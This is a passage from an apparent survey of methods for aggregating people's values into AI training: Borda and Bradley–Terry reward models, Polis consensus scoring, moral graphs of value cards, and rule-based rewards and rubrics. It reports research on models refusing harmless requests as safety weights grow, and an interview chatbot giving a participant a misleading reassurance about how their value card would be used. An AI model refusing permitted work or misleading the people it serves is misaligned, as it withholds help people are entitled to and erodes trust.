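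Another alternative, random dictatorship, picks one person at random and uses that person's weights. Cyclists would then decide 20% of disputes on average, and nobody would gain by lying. Freedman's later kidney method similarly draws a new set of weights for each pair that joins the pool. The standard objection is that random dictatorship leaves major decisions to chance and ignores everyone but the person selected. That objection seems stronger for one grave decision than for thousands of small ones, over which each group decides roughly its proportional share.

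### Models that vote on food deliveries

Conitzer and colleagues had suggested letting models of people's moral values vote on each decision. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) did this in *WeBuildAI* with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh. Shops and caterers offer it surplus food, its dispatchers choose a charity for each donation, and volunteers deliver it. A dispatcher might handle more than 100 donations on a busy day. Dispatchers often chose whichever charity was convenient, and 20% of the charities received 70% of the donations.

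A fairer distribution can mean longer drives, because donors are often in wealthier areas. The researchers therefore recruited people with different interests: three staff members, eight people from recipient charities, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six donors. Over a year, 15 of the 23 completed all the individual sessions.

Participants first compared pairs of possible recipients, which differed in features such as distance, local poverty and the date of their last donation. Software used these choices to estimate how much weight each person gave each feature. People could also write their own scoring rules, test them on new comparisons, and then pick whichever of the two models represented them better. They could therefore notice and correct a bad model, which visitors to the Moral Machine could not do.

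For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. Lee and colleagues give an example with two voters and three options. One voter ranks them *a*, *b*, *c* and the other *b*, *c*, *a*. First place earns two points and second place earns one, so *a* gets 2 points, *b* gets 3 and *c* gets 1. Option *b* wins because both voters rank it fairly high. The dispatcher makes the decision after seeing the recommended charities with their Borda scores, their average rank among each group of participants, and the features that made them stand out.

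In a test on past donations, the combined model distributed food more fairly than the human dispatchers had, without longer drives. Lee and colleagues also report that participants trusted the result and considered it fair, but these participants had volunteered and spent hours on their own models, so others might trust it less. The charities' clients did not take part, and the researchers relied on charity staff to represent them, partly because clients generally knew little about how the food reached them.

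This method keeps people's models separate until each decision, so a dispatcher can see that volunteers ranked a charity low and recipients ranked it high. Averaging the models would hide that conflict. But the method needs a ranking from every model for every decision. This is practical when using a few dozen people's models to decide where to send a van, and much less so when using 1.3 million people's models to decide what a car should do in a crash.

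### Reward models use the same arithmetic

An ordinary reward model pools people's choices by fitting a Bradley–Terry model, much as the earlier kidney study did. The main difference is that a neural network calculates each score from the text of the answer, whereas the kidney researchers used three named features.

The assumption about disagreement also carried over. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) point out in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this kind of fitting makes sense when people are making noisy guesses about a single truth. More judgments will help if one person misjudges which of two answers has the correct date, but there may be no single truth to find when people want different things from a chatbot.

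*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that the best Bradley–Terry fit ranks options in the same order as a Borda count. Reward models fitted this way can therefore have Borda's weaknesses, including its sensitivity to near-copies of an option.

Suppose 800 people prefer a blunt answer and 200 prefer a gentle one. If an answer gets a point each time a person prefers it to another answer, the blunt answer wins by 800 points to 200. Suppose we then add four slightly worse versions of the gentle answer, which everyone ranks just below the original. The blunt answer now gets five points from each of the 800 people and none from the other 200, for a total of 4,000. The original gentle answer gets four points from each of the 800 and five from each of the 200, for a total of 4,200, so it wins even though nobody has changed their mind. A training set could contain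 many similar gentle answers because the model that wrote them tends to be gentle. Researchers showed in 2025 that giving the comparisons different weights in the Bradley–Terry fit can solve this problem.

Ge and colleagues proved that reward models can fail two even simpler tests. Under the first, Pareto optimality, if everyone prefers one answer to another, the model must rank the preferred answer higher. The second, pairwise majority consistency, requires the model to agree with the majority on every pair of answers if it can produce a ranking that does.

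They studied models that add up weighted features. A simplified version of their proof uses four answers to the same request, scored on length and courtesy:

| Answer | Length | Courtesy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.05 |

Suppose 70% of people like long answers but care three times as much about courtesy. They rank the answers A, B, D, C. The other 30% care only about brevity and rank them D, C, B, A. Everyone therefore prefers D to C.

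Among A, B and C, A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each time with 70% of the votes. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices spaces the three scores equally. Going from C to B adds one point of length and one of courtesy, while going from B to A adds only one point of length. Since both steps raise the score by the same amount, the fitted weights are about 0.58 for length and 0 for courtesy. The model therefore ranks D below C because D is slightly shorter.

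In the full proof, Ge and colleagues include D and close copies of A and B in the comparisons, and the mistake remains. Everybody prefers D to C, but this has little effect because the two are so similar that ranking them wrongly barely worsens the fit. The result also fails the majority test, since 70% of people share a ranking that the model could have produced.

The proof covers Bradley–Terry and a broad family of other methods that penalise a model more heavily the more strongly its scores contradict people's choices. Ge and colleagues also prove that when scores must be weighted sums, every rule that considers only which answer the majority prefers in each pair sometimes overrides a unanimous preference.

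Their alternative starts from Copeland's rule. It first requires the model to respect every unanimous preference. It then considers the answers that some set of weights can put first, gives first place to the one that beats the most other answers by majority, and fills the remaining places in the same way. This method passes both tests. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents another algorithm and reports fewer violations of both tests than a weighted-feature Bradley–Terry model, on artificial and real data. It leaves more flexible reward models, and an efficient version for large numbers of answers, to future research.

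These results show what can go wrong but not how often. Ge and colleagues stress that their work is theoretical and not meant to outperform existing training methods. With no restriction on the scores, Bradley–Terry does respect unanimous preferences, so a large network that can adjust its own internal features may avoid many of these mistakes. It would still need a way to settle real disagreements, and the Borda count is only one of several reasonable options.

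### How Polis finds groups and scores statements

Polis finds groups from the votes alone, without data on who drives and who cycles. It arranges the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and fills in the missing votes with estimates. A technique called principal components analysis then finds the two directions in which people's votes vary most, and Polis uses these to place each person on a flat map. People who vote alike end up close together.

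A second technique, k-means clustering, divides the people on the map into groups. It places a centre for each group, assigns everyone to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The software tries different numbers of groups and keeps the number that separates people best.

The score for a statement *s*, which Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) defined in *Polis*, is the product over all groups *g*:

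GAC(*s*) = ∏<sub>g</sub> P(agree | *g*, *s*).

P(agree | *g*, *s*) is the estimated probability that a random member of group *g* votes "agree" on statement *s*. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* recommends adding 1 to the number of agreements and 2 to the number of votes before dividing. If nine of ten voters agree, the estimate is 10/12, or 83%, rather than 90%. If nobody in a group has voted, the estimate is 50%. Without this adjustment, a statement could top the list because the only three people who voted on it agreed.

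A statement with equal support in both of the public constitution's groups needs about 85% in each (√0.723) to reach Huang and colleagues' cut-off of 0.723. The average score was 0.64, equivalent to 80% support in each group, so participants agreed on most of what they voted on. If the software had found three groups, the same cut-off would have required about 90% support in each, and with five groups, about 94%. Organisers who reuse 0.723 with more groups could therefore apply a much stricter test without intending to.

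### Bland rules and small vetoes

Huang and colleagues chose this score partly to prevent a tyranny of the majority, but it may give a minority too much power. Suppose all 800 drivers and 144 of the 200 cyclists support a rule. The score is 1 × 0.72, just below the cut-off, so 56 people can defeat a rule that the other 944 want. They can do so even by voting "pass", which also lowers the rate of agreement.

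The score also favours the kind of vague principle that Klingefjord and colleagues complained about. In the city, "cars should be safe" would easily outscore both rules about speed.

A defender of group-aware consensus could reply that a general chatbot serves both groups, so it is reasonable to require support from both before training it on a rule. The public constitution also contained some specific principles, so broad support does not always require vague ones. The 56 cyclists can block a rule but cannot impose one of their own.

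But when a rule is left out, the company's other training settles the question. If 56 people's objections block a statement, the decision therefore passes from the other 944 to the developer, not to the objectors.

The veto also belongs only to people whom the software groups together. If 10% of each of two groups object to a rule because it would harm them, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the rule passes easily. A disabled minority spread evenly across two political camps, for example, would get no special protection.

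Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism in *The Structure of Bridging*: a single division into groups can miss important disagreements. They also show that multiplying the groups' support rates favours small groups. Suppose 100 people are divided into groups of 70 and 30, and 60 of them support a statement. If 60% of each group support it, the score is 0.36. If all 30 people in the small group and 30 of the 70 in the large one support it, the score rises to 0.43, although most of the large group does not support it.

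This is because, for fixed groups, the product ranks statements by the number of pairs of supporters from different groups. In the city, keeping up with traffic has 760 × 100 = 76,000 such pairs, and obeying the limit has 600 × 150 = 90,000. Each additional cyclist who supports a statement adds hundreds of pairs, one with each supporting driver. Remesh, a platform that the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya, instead uses the lower of the two groups' support rates. It would also choose obeying the limit, by 0.75 to 0.50, but in the example with 70 and 30 people it would prefer equal support in both groups.

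Blair and colleagues propose replacing the single division with many. Their method divides people by whether they support each statement in the conversation, one statement at a time. For each division, it measures how well the statement being scored appeals to both sides, and then it averages the results. In one version, a statement scores highly if its supporters often disagree with each other about the other statements. In tests on French election data and Polis conversations, the new scores were much less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's own scores. That would have been useful for the public constitution, where most votes were missing.

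This addresses the problem of hidden groups, but not the preference for uncontroversial rules, which is inherent in searching for agreement. The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* acknowledges that observers have asked whether Polis is meant to survey a population or develop a consensus. A statement that splits people 55 to 45 is an important finding for a survey, but a consensus method discards it. *Computing Consensus* (2026) argues that technologists who offer to save democracy with such tools are also promoting a particular idea of democracy.

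### Adding up opinions and justifying a decision

Some critics reject the whole approach. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that some people are prejudiced, and that no way of combining facts about what people want shows what is right. The paper criticizes Noothigattu's system, but its argument applies equally to a Borda count or a consensus score.

Noothigattu and colleagues argue that society's view is a reasonable fallback, because ethicists have failed for centuries to agree on the correct principles and a car in an emergency has to do something. They do not claim that the average voter is right, and they hoped to add ethical and legal principles over time, so that the vote would decide only what those principles leave open. Their argument is good if the aim is a decision that people can accept despite their disagreement, but it is weak if most voters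 share a prejudice that nobody has screened out.

*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) argues that combining individual preferences is not enough for democratic control of an algorithm. As its title suggests, people may object to the options themselves. Visitors to the Moral Machine could choose who died but not propose slower cars. Polis participants, however, could write their own statements.

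Participants in these projects did not choose the procedure either, and in the city, the procedure alone decides whether cars may speed. Organisers can at least let others check how much the result depends on the procedure. Huang and colleagues published their participants' anonymised votes and the code that produced the constitution, so anyone who prefers a simple majority or Blair's scores can work out which statements would have qualified under that method.

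## Value cards and moral graphs

Averages, votes and consensus scores all give more influence to views that more people share. Klingefjord and colleagues think this is a poor way to combine values, because people's values improve with experience. A mother who has raised three teenagers may know something about discipline that most people have yet to learn, but averaging would give her view little influence. The researchers describe this as choosing "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". Averaging also ignores context, since a value that suits a family of 12 may not suit somebody who lives alone.

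Their alternative, Moral Graph Elicitation, was one of the projects OpenAI funded in 2023. A chatbot interviews each participant and writes a value card for them. Participants then judge whether somebody who moved from one card to another became wiser, and these judgments link the cards into a moral graph. The researchers compare this to Wikipedia, where many people work on one shared text.

### What counts as a value, and as wiser

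The researchers start from the philosopher Charles Taylor's view that values are the "not merely instrumental" criteria people use to make choices. If you are picking a restaurant for dinner with a close friend, you need one that is open and want one where you can talk intimately. Being open is only a means to having dinner, but intimacy is part of what you cherish about the friendship, so only intimacy counts as a value.

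Klingefjord and colleagues use the term "attentional policy" for each thing a person attends to when making a choice. A policy is constitutive if the person considers attending to that thing part of living well. The researchers define a value as a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice. They admit that the line between instrumental and intrinsic criteria is a bit vague.

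In a moral graph, "wiser" is relative to one person and one context. A person considers value A wiser than value B if, once they have learned to choose by A, they no longer need to choose by B in that context. This might be because A clarifies what was important about B, or because A balances B against something else that matters. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might learn to attend to what the listener needs to know, and no longer see the two as conflicting. The definition compares two values at a time, so it does not require agreement on an ultimate principle such as maximising pleasure.

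### From an interview to a card

In the trial, participants chose one of three prompts that a user might send to ChatGPT. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In the second, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old behave when he refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer. In the third, a user asks what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

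Participants first wrote what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. The interviewing chatbot, built on GPT-4, then asked what they had attended to in similar choices of their own, what good thing a rule was meant to protect, or what someone they admired would attend to. It was instructed to check that these considerations were not only means to another end before it drafted a card. Participants could ask it to change the draft. The researchers report that 97% of participants ended up with a card.

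They published one interview in full. The participant began by writing that the girl should not have an abortion because life is sacred to God, the baby has a soul, and it would be murder. The chatbot asked about a decision in which faith had guided them. They described a time when they had thought they were pregnant and had been frightened, and said that they now look to the Bible for guidance. The chatbot then wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", which instructs ChatGPT to help users keep to their religious beliefs. Lightly reworded, it lists four things to attend to:

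- situations in which the user's religious beliefs guide their decisions
- feelings of loyalty and blessing that come with keeping religious principles
- actions that fit the user's beliefs
- consequences of failing to keep to those beliefs

The participant approved the card for Christians but objected to encouraging Muslims or Buddhists to follow religions the participant considered false. The chatbot replied that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users", but the participant still said no. When the chatbot asked again, only about the participant's own conversations with ChatGPT, the participant answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians," and the chatbot thanked them for submitting their value.

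This reassurance was misleading. *OpenAI x DFT* (2023), an earlier report on the trial by the researchers' own organisation, the Meaning Alignment Institute, describes the goal as a single model that people across ideologies and cultures can all consider wise.

The card also leaves out the participant's first reason, that the baby has a soul, and mentions only the user's beliefs. Klingefjord and colleagues classify "Abortion is Murder" as an ideological statement and look for a more personal value behind it. This is defensible because the question was how a chatbot should talk to a girl in difficulty, and people who disagree about abortion may well agree about that. But much of the disagreement about abortion is over whether a fetus has a moral claim of its own, and someone can sincerely believe that it does without repeating a slogan. The interview may therefore produce agreement partly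 by leaving out what people disagree about.

The next step is to merge equivalent cards. Software looks for existing cards with similar considerations, and a language model judges whether any of them expresses the same value. Two cards match only if they direct a person's attention to exactly the same things and both participants would call any remaining difference an oversight. If there is a match, the participant sees the existing card instead of a new one and says how well it fits. The trial ended with 85 distinct cards, and 95% of participants felt that their merged card represented them well. By contrast, Huang and colleagues merged the public constitution's statements without asking the people who had written them.

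### Stories about becoming wiser

To find out how the cards relate, GPT-4 picked pairs in which one card might be a wiser version of the other and wrote a story about someone who moved from one to the other. One story uses the cards "Inspiring Discipline" and "Igniting Curiosity" in the context "When motivation is an issue". The narrator sticks to routines but feels exhausted and uninspired. A chat with a friend about astronomy leads to hours of happy research, and the narrator concludes that curiosity is a better source of achievement than discipline. Each participant read three such stories and said whether the person had become wiser, with "not sure" as an option.

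A story like this is an argument for one answer. It is also about an adult with a hobby, whereas the parent in the trial has a son who will not do his homework. GPT-4 could just as easily have written about someone who moved from one interest to another, finished nothing, and eventually learned the value of a routine. Many readers might call that person wiser too. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model may bias the stories and that they do not know how much a convincing story can sway people. Showing half of the participants an equally convincing story for the opposite answer would help measure this.

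The procedure is also closer to voting than the word "wiser" suggests. By the researchers' definition, only someone who has learned to choose by A can say that A is wiser than B. Participants instead gave their opinion of a fictional person, and the researchers counted the opinions. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, a majority is enough to create a link. The Meaning Alignment Institute described a stricter rule in 2023, which rejected a link if a substantial minority thought it should run the other way or if the answers were too mixed. Under that rule, the researchers dropped only two of 71 candidate links for disagreement about the direction. The final graph has 100 links, and 500 people judged three stories each, so there were at most 15 judgments per link on average.

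Participants are still asked whether one value improves on another, whereas in an ordinary vote they would choose the one they like. This is an advantage only if they keep the two questions separate. The researchers could have checked by asking another group which card in each pair they preferred. If the answers had matched, the word "wiser" would have done little more than make the preferred card sound better.

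### From links to a ranking

The researchers rank the cards with PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages. It scores each card by the share of time that someone moving from card to card would spend there in the long run. In the standard version, this person starts at a random card, then at each step follows a link to a wiser card 85% of the time and jumps to a random card the other 15%. If a card has no outgoing link, they always jump to a random card.

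Suppose that one context has four cards: Discipline, Rewards, Curiosity and Shared Interests. Participants judge Curiosity wiser than Discipline and wiser than Rewards, and they judge Shared Interests wiser than Curiosity. Random jumps bring every card the same amount, *t*. The scores are therefore

Discipline = *t*,

Rewards = *t*,

Curiosity = *t* + 0.85(*t* + *t*) = 2.7*t*,

Shared Interests = *t* + 0.85(2.7*t*) ≈ 3.3*t*.

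The four scores must add up to 1, so *t* is about 0.125. The last column of the table shows what happens if the link from Curiosity to Shared Interests is missing.

| Card | Links in its favour | Score | Score without the last link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discipline | 0 | 0.125 | 0.175 |
| Rewards | 0 | 0.125 | 0.175 |
| Curiosity | 2 | 0.338 | 0.474 |
| Shared Interests | 1 | 0.412 | 0.175 |

Shared Interests comes first although only one link points to it, because that link passes on the support that Curiosity received. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know, then asking those people the same question. This method gives an unusual but well-informed value a chance to win. It also makes the result fragile. Without that link, Shared Interests would fall from first place to joint last, and a few people's reactions to one story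 could decide whether the link exists.

The method assumes that if one card is wiser than a second, and the second is wiser than a third, then the first is wiser than the third. The example relies on this assumption, because nobody in it compared Shared Interests with Discipline. The researchers think the assumption holds for at least one step and want more research on longer chains. They ignored the links in one small loop in the real graph, where following the links to wiser cards leads back to the start. They expect loops where a dispute is really about power, and suggest settling such disputes by voting or by giving people separate models.

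### Six criteria and a trial with 500 Americans

Klingefjord and colleagues call the result of a process like this an alignment target, a data structure that engineers can turn into an objective for training a model. They set six criteria for a good alignment target and looked for evidence on each in their trial, which took participants a median of 15 minutes.

| Criterion | Requirement | Evidence offered |
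|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | It is clear which values apply when, and what they require | An example conversation |
| Generalizable | The values transfer to new situations | People chose cards written for other prompts as often as cards for their own |
| Scalable | More participants produce wiser values | A value common among people with relevant experience rose in the ranking |
| Robust | Outsiders cannot easily influence the result | People with ideological first answers felt as well represented as others |
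| Legitimate | The people affected endorse the values | 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the graph fair |
| Auditable | People can inspect the values and where they came from | Each winning card leads back to participants' input |

For the robustness test, a language model rated how ideological each participant's first message was. The researchers found no correlation between these ratings and participants' answers to a survey question about whether the values they had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. This is encouraging, since people with strong political views might have felt that the chatbot was trying to convert them. But the survey measured only how participants felt, so it doesn't show whether an outsider could change the graph. To test that, organisers could show some participants a campaign advertisement first and see whether different cards won.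 The researchers note that they considered only well-meaning participants and left malicious ones for later.

In the test of generalizability, participants saw a mix of cards from all three prompts and selected those they thought wise for their own prompt. They selected 38.2% of the cards written for their own prompt and 38.3% of the others. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the cards transfer well. It could equally mean that the cards are too general for the difference between advice about abortion and a question about rioters' weapons to matter, which would be evidence that they aren't fine-grained. Software also chose the six cards each person saw, partly for their similarity to that person's own card, so many cards that would not have transferred may never have been shown.

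The evidence that expertise rises in the moral graph is that "Informed Autonomy" rose, and this was the most common value among participants who had had or considered an abortion. A language model identified these participants from their interviews. Together they expressed 20 different values, and the researchers do not report how the other 19 did. Comparing how all 20 did with how the values of participants without this experience did would show whether experience had anything to do with a value's rise.

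### Satisfaction as evidence of legitimacy

The 89% who thought the graph fair had judged only their own card's position, not the whole graph. Each participant saw their card beside two neighbours, one that others had judged wiser and one less wise, and said whether their card's position was fair. Later descriptions are broader. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 89% agreed that both the process and the output were fair.

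Paid participants may approve of almost any pleasant 15-minute exercise, so the researchers also ran two Polis votes with 300 Americans each. One repeated the exercise behind the public constitution and the other used the abortion prompt. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every relevant survey question, which makes politeness a less likely explanation for its high ratings. However, the groups differed in more than the form of the result, because its participants had a personal conversation with an attentive chatbot while the Polis participants clicked through strangers' statements. To test whether the graph itself made people more satisfied, organisers could give everyone the same interview and then have half of them vote on the cards in the ordinary way.

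The participants also judged the procedure without seeing a model trained on its result. The institute expected satisfaction to fall once moral graphs had consequences that some people disliked. Approval from a participant who had been told that a card would not guide answers to other users cannot count as endorsement of a model for everyone.

Edelman and colleagues, who include all three researchers behind the trial, make a related argument against collecting values as unstructured text. They write that when a person develops their wishes in a long dialogue with an AI, satisfaction "may reflect successful preference elicitation, or subtle manipulation". The same doubt applies to a chatbot that summarises what people care about and asks whether they agree. The chatbot may be helping them, since 71% said the process had clarified their thinking, and many people do understand their values better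 after talking about them. Interviewing the same people again, with a different chatbot or a human, would show whether they arrive at similar cards.

GPT-4 also wrote the cards and the stories, and language models helped merge the cards and described the contexts. Participants supplied the first answers, approved or corrected their cards, and judged the stories. Two teams using different language models might therefore get different graphs from the same public.

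### Where cards differ from weighted features

A moral graph partly resembles a feature-weight model. Cards, like features, are named considerations that anyone can read and dispute. Contexts restrict where a card applies, while a weighted model needs extra weights for combinations of features to do the same. Links rank cards, as the sizes of weights rank features, but they don't measure how much more one card matters than another.

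A moral graph ranks considerations, but their order does not determine which answer is better. Order may have been enough in the kidney simulations, where changing the sizes of the scores hardly affected who received a kidney, but those scores ranked whole patients, and the program only had to pick the higher one.

Suppose the parent with the 10-year-old gets two answers. One proposes a fixed homework hour and scores 2 for discipline and 0 for curiosity. The other suggests connecting the homework to the boy's favourite game and scores 0 for discipline and 1 for curiosity. If discipline has a weight of 2 and curiosity a weight of 3, the first answer wins by 4 points to 3, even though curiosity has the larger weight. In a moral graph where curiosity is wiser than discipline, the second answer wins, because the wiser value replaces the other instead of being traded off against it. Someone who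 chooses by curiosity is supposed to no longer need discipline. The PageRank scores of 0.412 and 0.338 can't be used as weights, because they describe the pattern of links and not how much people care about each value.

The example also assumes that somebody can score an answer for curiosity. A hospital can look up a patient's age, but people may disagree about whether an answer offers "opportunities to guide the user towards their passions", one of the considerations on the real curiosity card.

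Finally, a moral graph can leave two values unranked, whereas weights produce a verdict in every case. Participants judged neither igniting curiosity nor fostering a healthy family environment to be wiser than the other, so the graph has no link between them. Klingefjord and colleagues accept such gaps and leave these choices to the model's discretion. That seems better than inventing an order that people do not hold, though the model then decides based on whatever it learned elsewhere.

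### What has followed in training

Klingefjord and colleagues left model training for future work and described two ways to do it. Engineers could identify the context of a conversation, look up the highest-ranking card for it, and have people or a language model rate answers by how well they follow the card. They would repeat this as the conversation changed, because a parent who starts to panic may need a different value from one who wants tips about homework. Alternatively, they could train a reward model to prefer answers based on a wiser card over those based on a less wise one.

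The researchers also tried giving cards to GPT-4 without training it. In their version of the Ritalin conversation, GPT-4 retrieved cards for each turn and reasoned about which considerations applied. The conversation with Claude 2.1 used a different model and different instructions, so comparing the two cannot show how much the cards contributed.

In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord asked for funding to train an open model on synthetic data and have paid workers evaluate it. The final report on that grant contains no results. The Meaning Alignment Institute did release a model, *WiseLLama-8B* (2024), a version of Meta's small Llama 3.1 model. It marks passages in its answers with the consideration behind them. The considerations in its training data came from a language model reasoning about made-up conversations, not from the 500 Americans. The institute's description of the model includes no test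 results. An undated project page from the institute lists a larger moral graph, also synthetic, as work in progress. There appears to be no published test of a model trained on the public's graph.

Edelman and colleagues still regard the approach as promising. They class moral graphs as "thick models of value", meaning models that commit to an account of what values are and how they relate. They contrast these with constitutions and with preference models such as those used in kidney exchanges. They argue that telling a language model only to be helpful leaves unclear whether it should give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the concepts. Value cards would be more specific, but a language model would still have to interpret their wording. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical". Their open questions include whether values elicited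 this way can reliably guide an AI agent and whether the method works for larger and more diverse populations.

Researchers can also obtain structured values without interviewing anyone. For the dataset ValuePrism, GPT-4 wrote the values, rights and duties that might bear on many everyday situations, and people then checked samples of its work. Kaleido, a model trained on the dataset, lists considerations for a new situation and estimates whether each supports or opposes the action. For a lie that spares a friend's feelings, it might list kindness in favour and honesty against. This method is much cheaper than 500 interviews and covers far more situations, but the public only reviews what a model wrote. Reviewers can reject a bad entry, but they are less likely to notice a missing value.

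## Weighted rules and rubrics in language model training

Constitutions and moral graphs don't give values numerical weights, but such weights have returned in another part of language model training, the reward that indicates how good an answer was. The reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria that the answer meets. This resembles the kidney study's sum of feature weights, except that the features are now sentences and a language model decides whether each one is true of the answer. Developers, experts or other language models have usually written the criteria. The main exception is OpenAI's CoVal, in which members of the public wrote and scored them.

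### Short statements that a model can check

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method OpenAI developed to teach models when and how to refuse a request. Human feedback had caused problems. For example, some annotators preferred answers that gave suicidal users a US hotline number, which would not help users elsewhere. The researchers also thought that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" left the model too much discretion.

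The researchers divided the desired behaviour into 21 propositions, which are true-or-false statements about an answer, such as that it contains a short apology or that it criticises the user's morals. Whether a proposition is desirable depends on the request. Someone asking for help with a crime should get a brief apology and a refusal, while someone who wants to die should get sympathy and gentle encouragement to seek help. For each type of request, their rules sort answers into five classes, from "ideal" to "disallowed".

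A language model called the grader estimates the probability that each proposition is true, and software combines these estimates into a probability for each class. All these probabilities serve as features. If φ<sub>i</sub> is a feature and *w*<sub>i</sub> is its weight, the reward for an answer is

*R*<sub>total</sub> = *R*<sub>ordinary</sub> + *w*<sub>1</sub>φ<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>φ<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>N</sub>φ<sub>N</sub>.

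*R*<sub>ordinary</sub> is the score from a normal reward model, here trained only on helpfulness. The rest of the sum is the rule-based reward.

### Three answers to a dangerous request

In one experiment, Mu and colleagues used only the five classes and set their weights by hand. They gave ideal answers a weight of 1, acceptable answers with flaws in style 1/3, unacceptable or illogical answers −1/3, and disallowed answers −1. The table applies these weights to three answers to a user who asks how to build a bomb, using invented scores and probabilities.

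| Answer | Ordinary reward | Grader's probabilities | Rule-based reward | Total | Total with weights × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apologises briefly and refuses | 0.5 | 90% ideal, 10% flawed style | 0.93 | 1.43 | 9.83 |
| Lectures the user and refuses | 0.6 | 20% flawed style, 80% unacceptable | −0.20 | 0.40 | −1.40 |
| Gives the instructions | 1.5 | 5% unacceptable, 95% disallowed | −0.97 | 0.53 | −8.17 |

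The brief refusal scores highest, but the instructions score above the lecture because the ordinary reward model rates them so highly. Multiplying the weights by ten puts the answers in the right order. Unlike in the kidney simulations, the sizes of the weights matter here, because the rules have to outweigh the reward model's score, which doesn't take them into account.

Larger weights can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. With the weights multiplied by ten, a medium-sized model avoided unsafe content in 98.6% of its answers and complied with 87.7% of harmless requests, compared with 96.2% and 90.3% with the original weights. (The published table seems to have two column headings swapped, but the direction is clear from the text.) The choice of weights therefore partly determines how many harmless requests a model refuses for each additional unsafe answer it avoids.

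### How software fits the weights

In the main experiments, software chose the weights. For each of about 6,700 requests, a language model wrote four answers with known qualities, such as one perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with the forbidden content. OpenAI's rules could then rank the answers without asking anybody. For every pair in which answer *a* should beat answer *b*, the software calculates a penalty:

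max(0, 1 + *R*<sub>total</sub>(*b*) − *R*<sub>total</sub>(*a*)).

This penalty, called a hinge loss, is zero if the better answer leads by at least one point, and it grows as the lead shrinks below that or reverses. With the original weights, the brief refusal leads the lecture by 1.03, so that pair has no penalty. The refusal leads the instructions by only 0.90, for a penalty of 0.10, and the lecture trails the instructions by 0.13, for a penalty of 1.13. The software adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are only about 20 weights.

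These weights only determine how strongly to enforce a ranking that OpenAI's staff had already chosen, whereas the kidney weights summarise people's choices between cases. Mu and colleagues assume that "relevant stakeholders" have already agreed on a policy, and treat how to reach that agreement as outside the scope of their work.

### Safer answers or fewer refusals

The researchers compared three models of roughly GPT-4's size. One learned only from feedback on helpfulness, one also learned from human feedback on safety, and one used the rule-based reward. Members of the team judged the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

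| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human feedback on safety | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rule-based model has the highest F1 score, which is a kind of average of the other two columns. But F1 weights the two percentages equally, and even the model without safety training has a higher F1 score than the model trained with human feedback on safety. Someone who thinks bomb instructions are much worse than an unnecessary refusal could reasonably prefer the human-feedback model. On unsafe requests from real chatbot users, automated checks found forbidden content in about 4% of the rule-based model's answers and 0.2% of the human-feedback model's.

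These results are from 2024 and concern models that newer ones have long since surpassed, but researchers still use the method's basic design. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains reasoning models with a safety reward that is also a weighted sum, and reports that giving one part four times the weight of the others made training unstable. Other researchers have extended weighted criteria from refusals to ordinary questions.

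### A separate rubric for every question

OpenAI's rules covered a few types of request, whereas *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave each question its own rubric. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, had language models write rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, usually with a reference answer. The models labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers weighted these 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively.

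"Rubrics as Rewards" compares two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In the first, a grader checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the weight of all the criteria. In the second, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single grade from 1 to 10. The second method produced the best models overall. Compared with a grader that had no rubric, it improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test.

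Gunjal and colleagues concede that a weighted sum is easier to interpret, though it can be brittle and hard to tune. With a single grade, the grader weights the criteria itself, and nobody can look up the weights it used. Removing the importance labels made little difference, and the score on part of HealthBench rose slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%. Even without labels, the grader may give a safe dose more weight than a tidy explanation. People are less likely to agree about what matters most in an answer about abortion, so leaving the weights to the grader would be harder to justify there.

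Expert knowledge made more difference. Models trained with physicians' rubrics scored 34.8% on HealthBench. Models did about as well, at 35.9%, when a language model wrote the rubrics from reference answers, but scored only 32.0% when it wrote them without reference answers.

### Who writes rubrics in 2026

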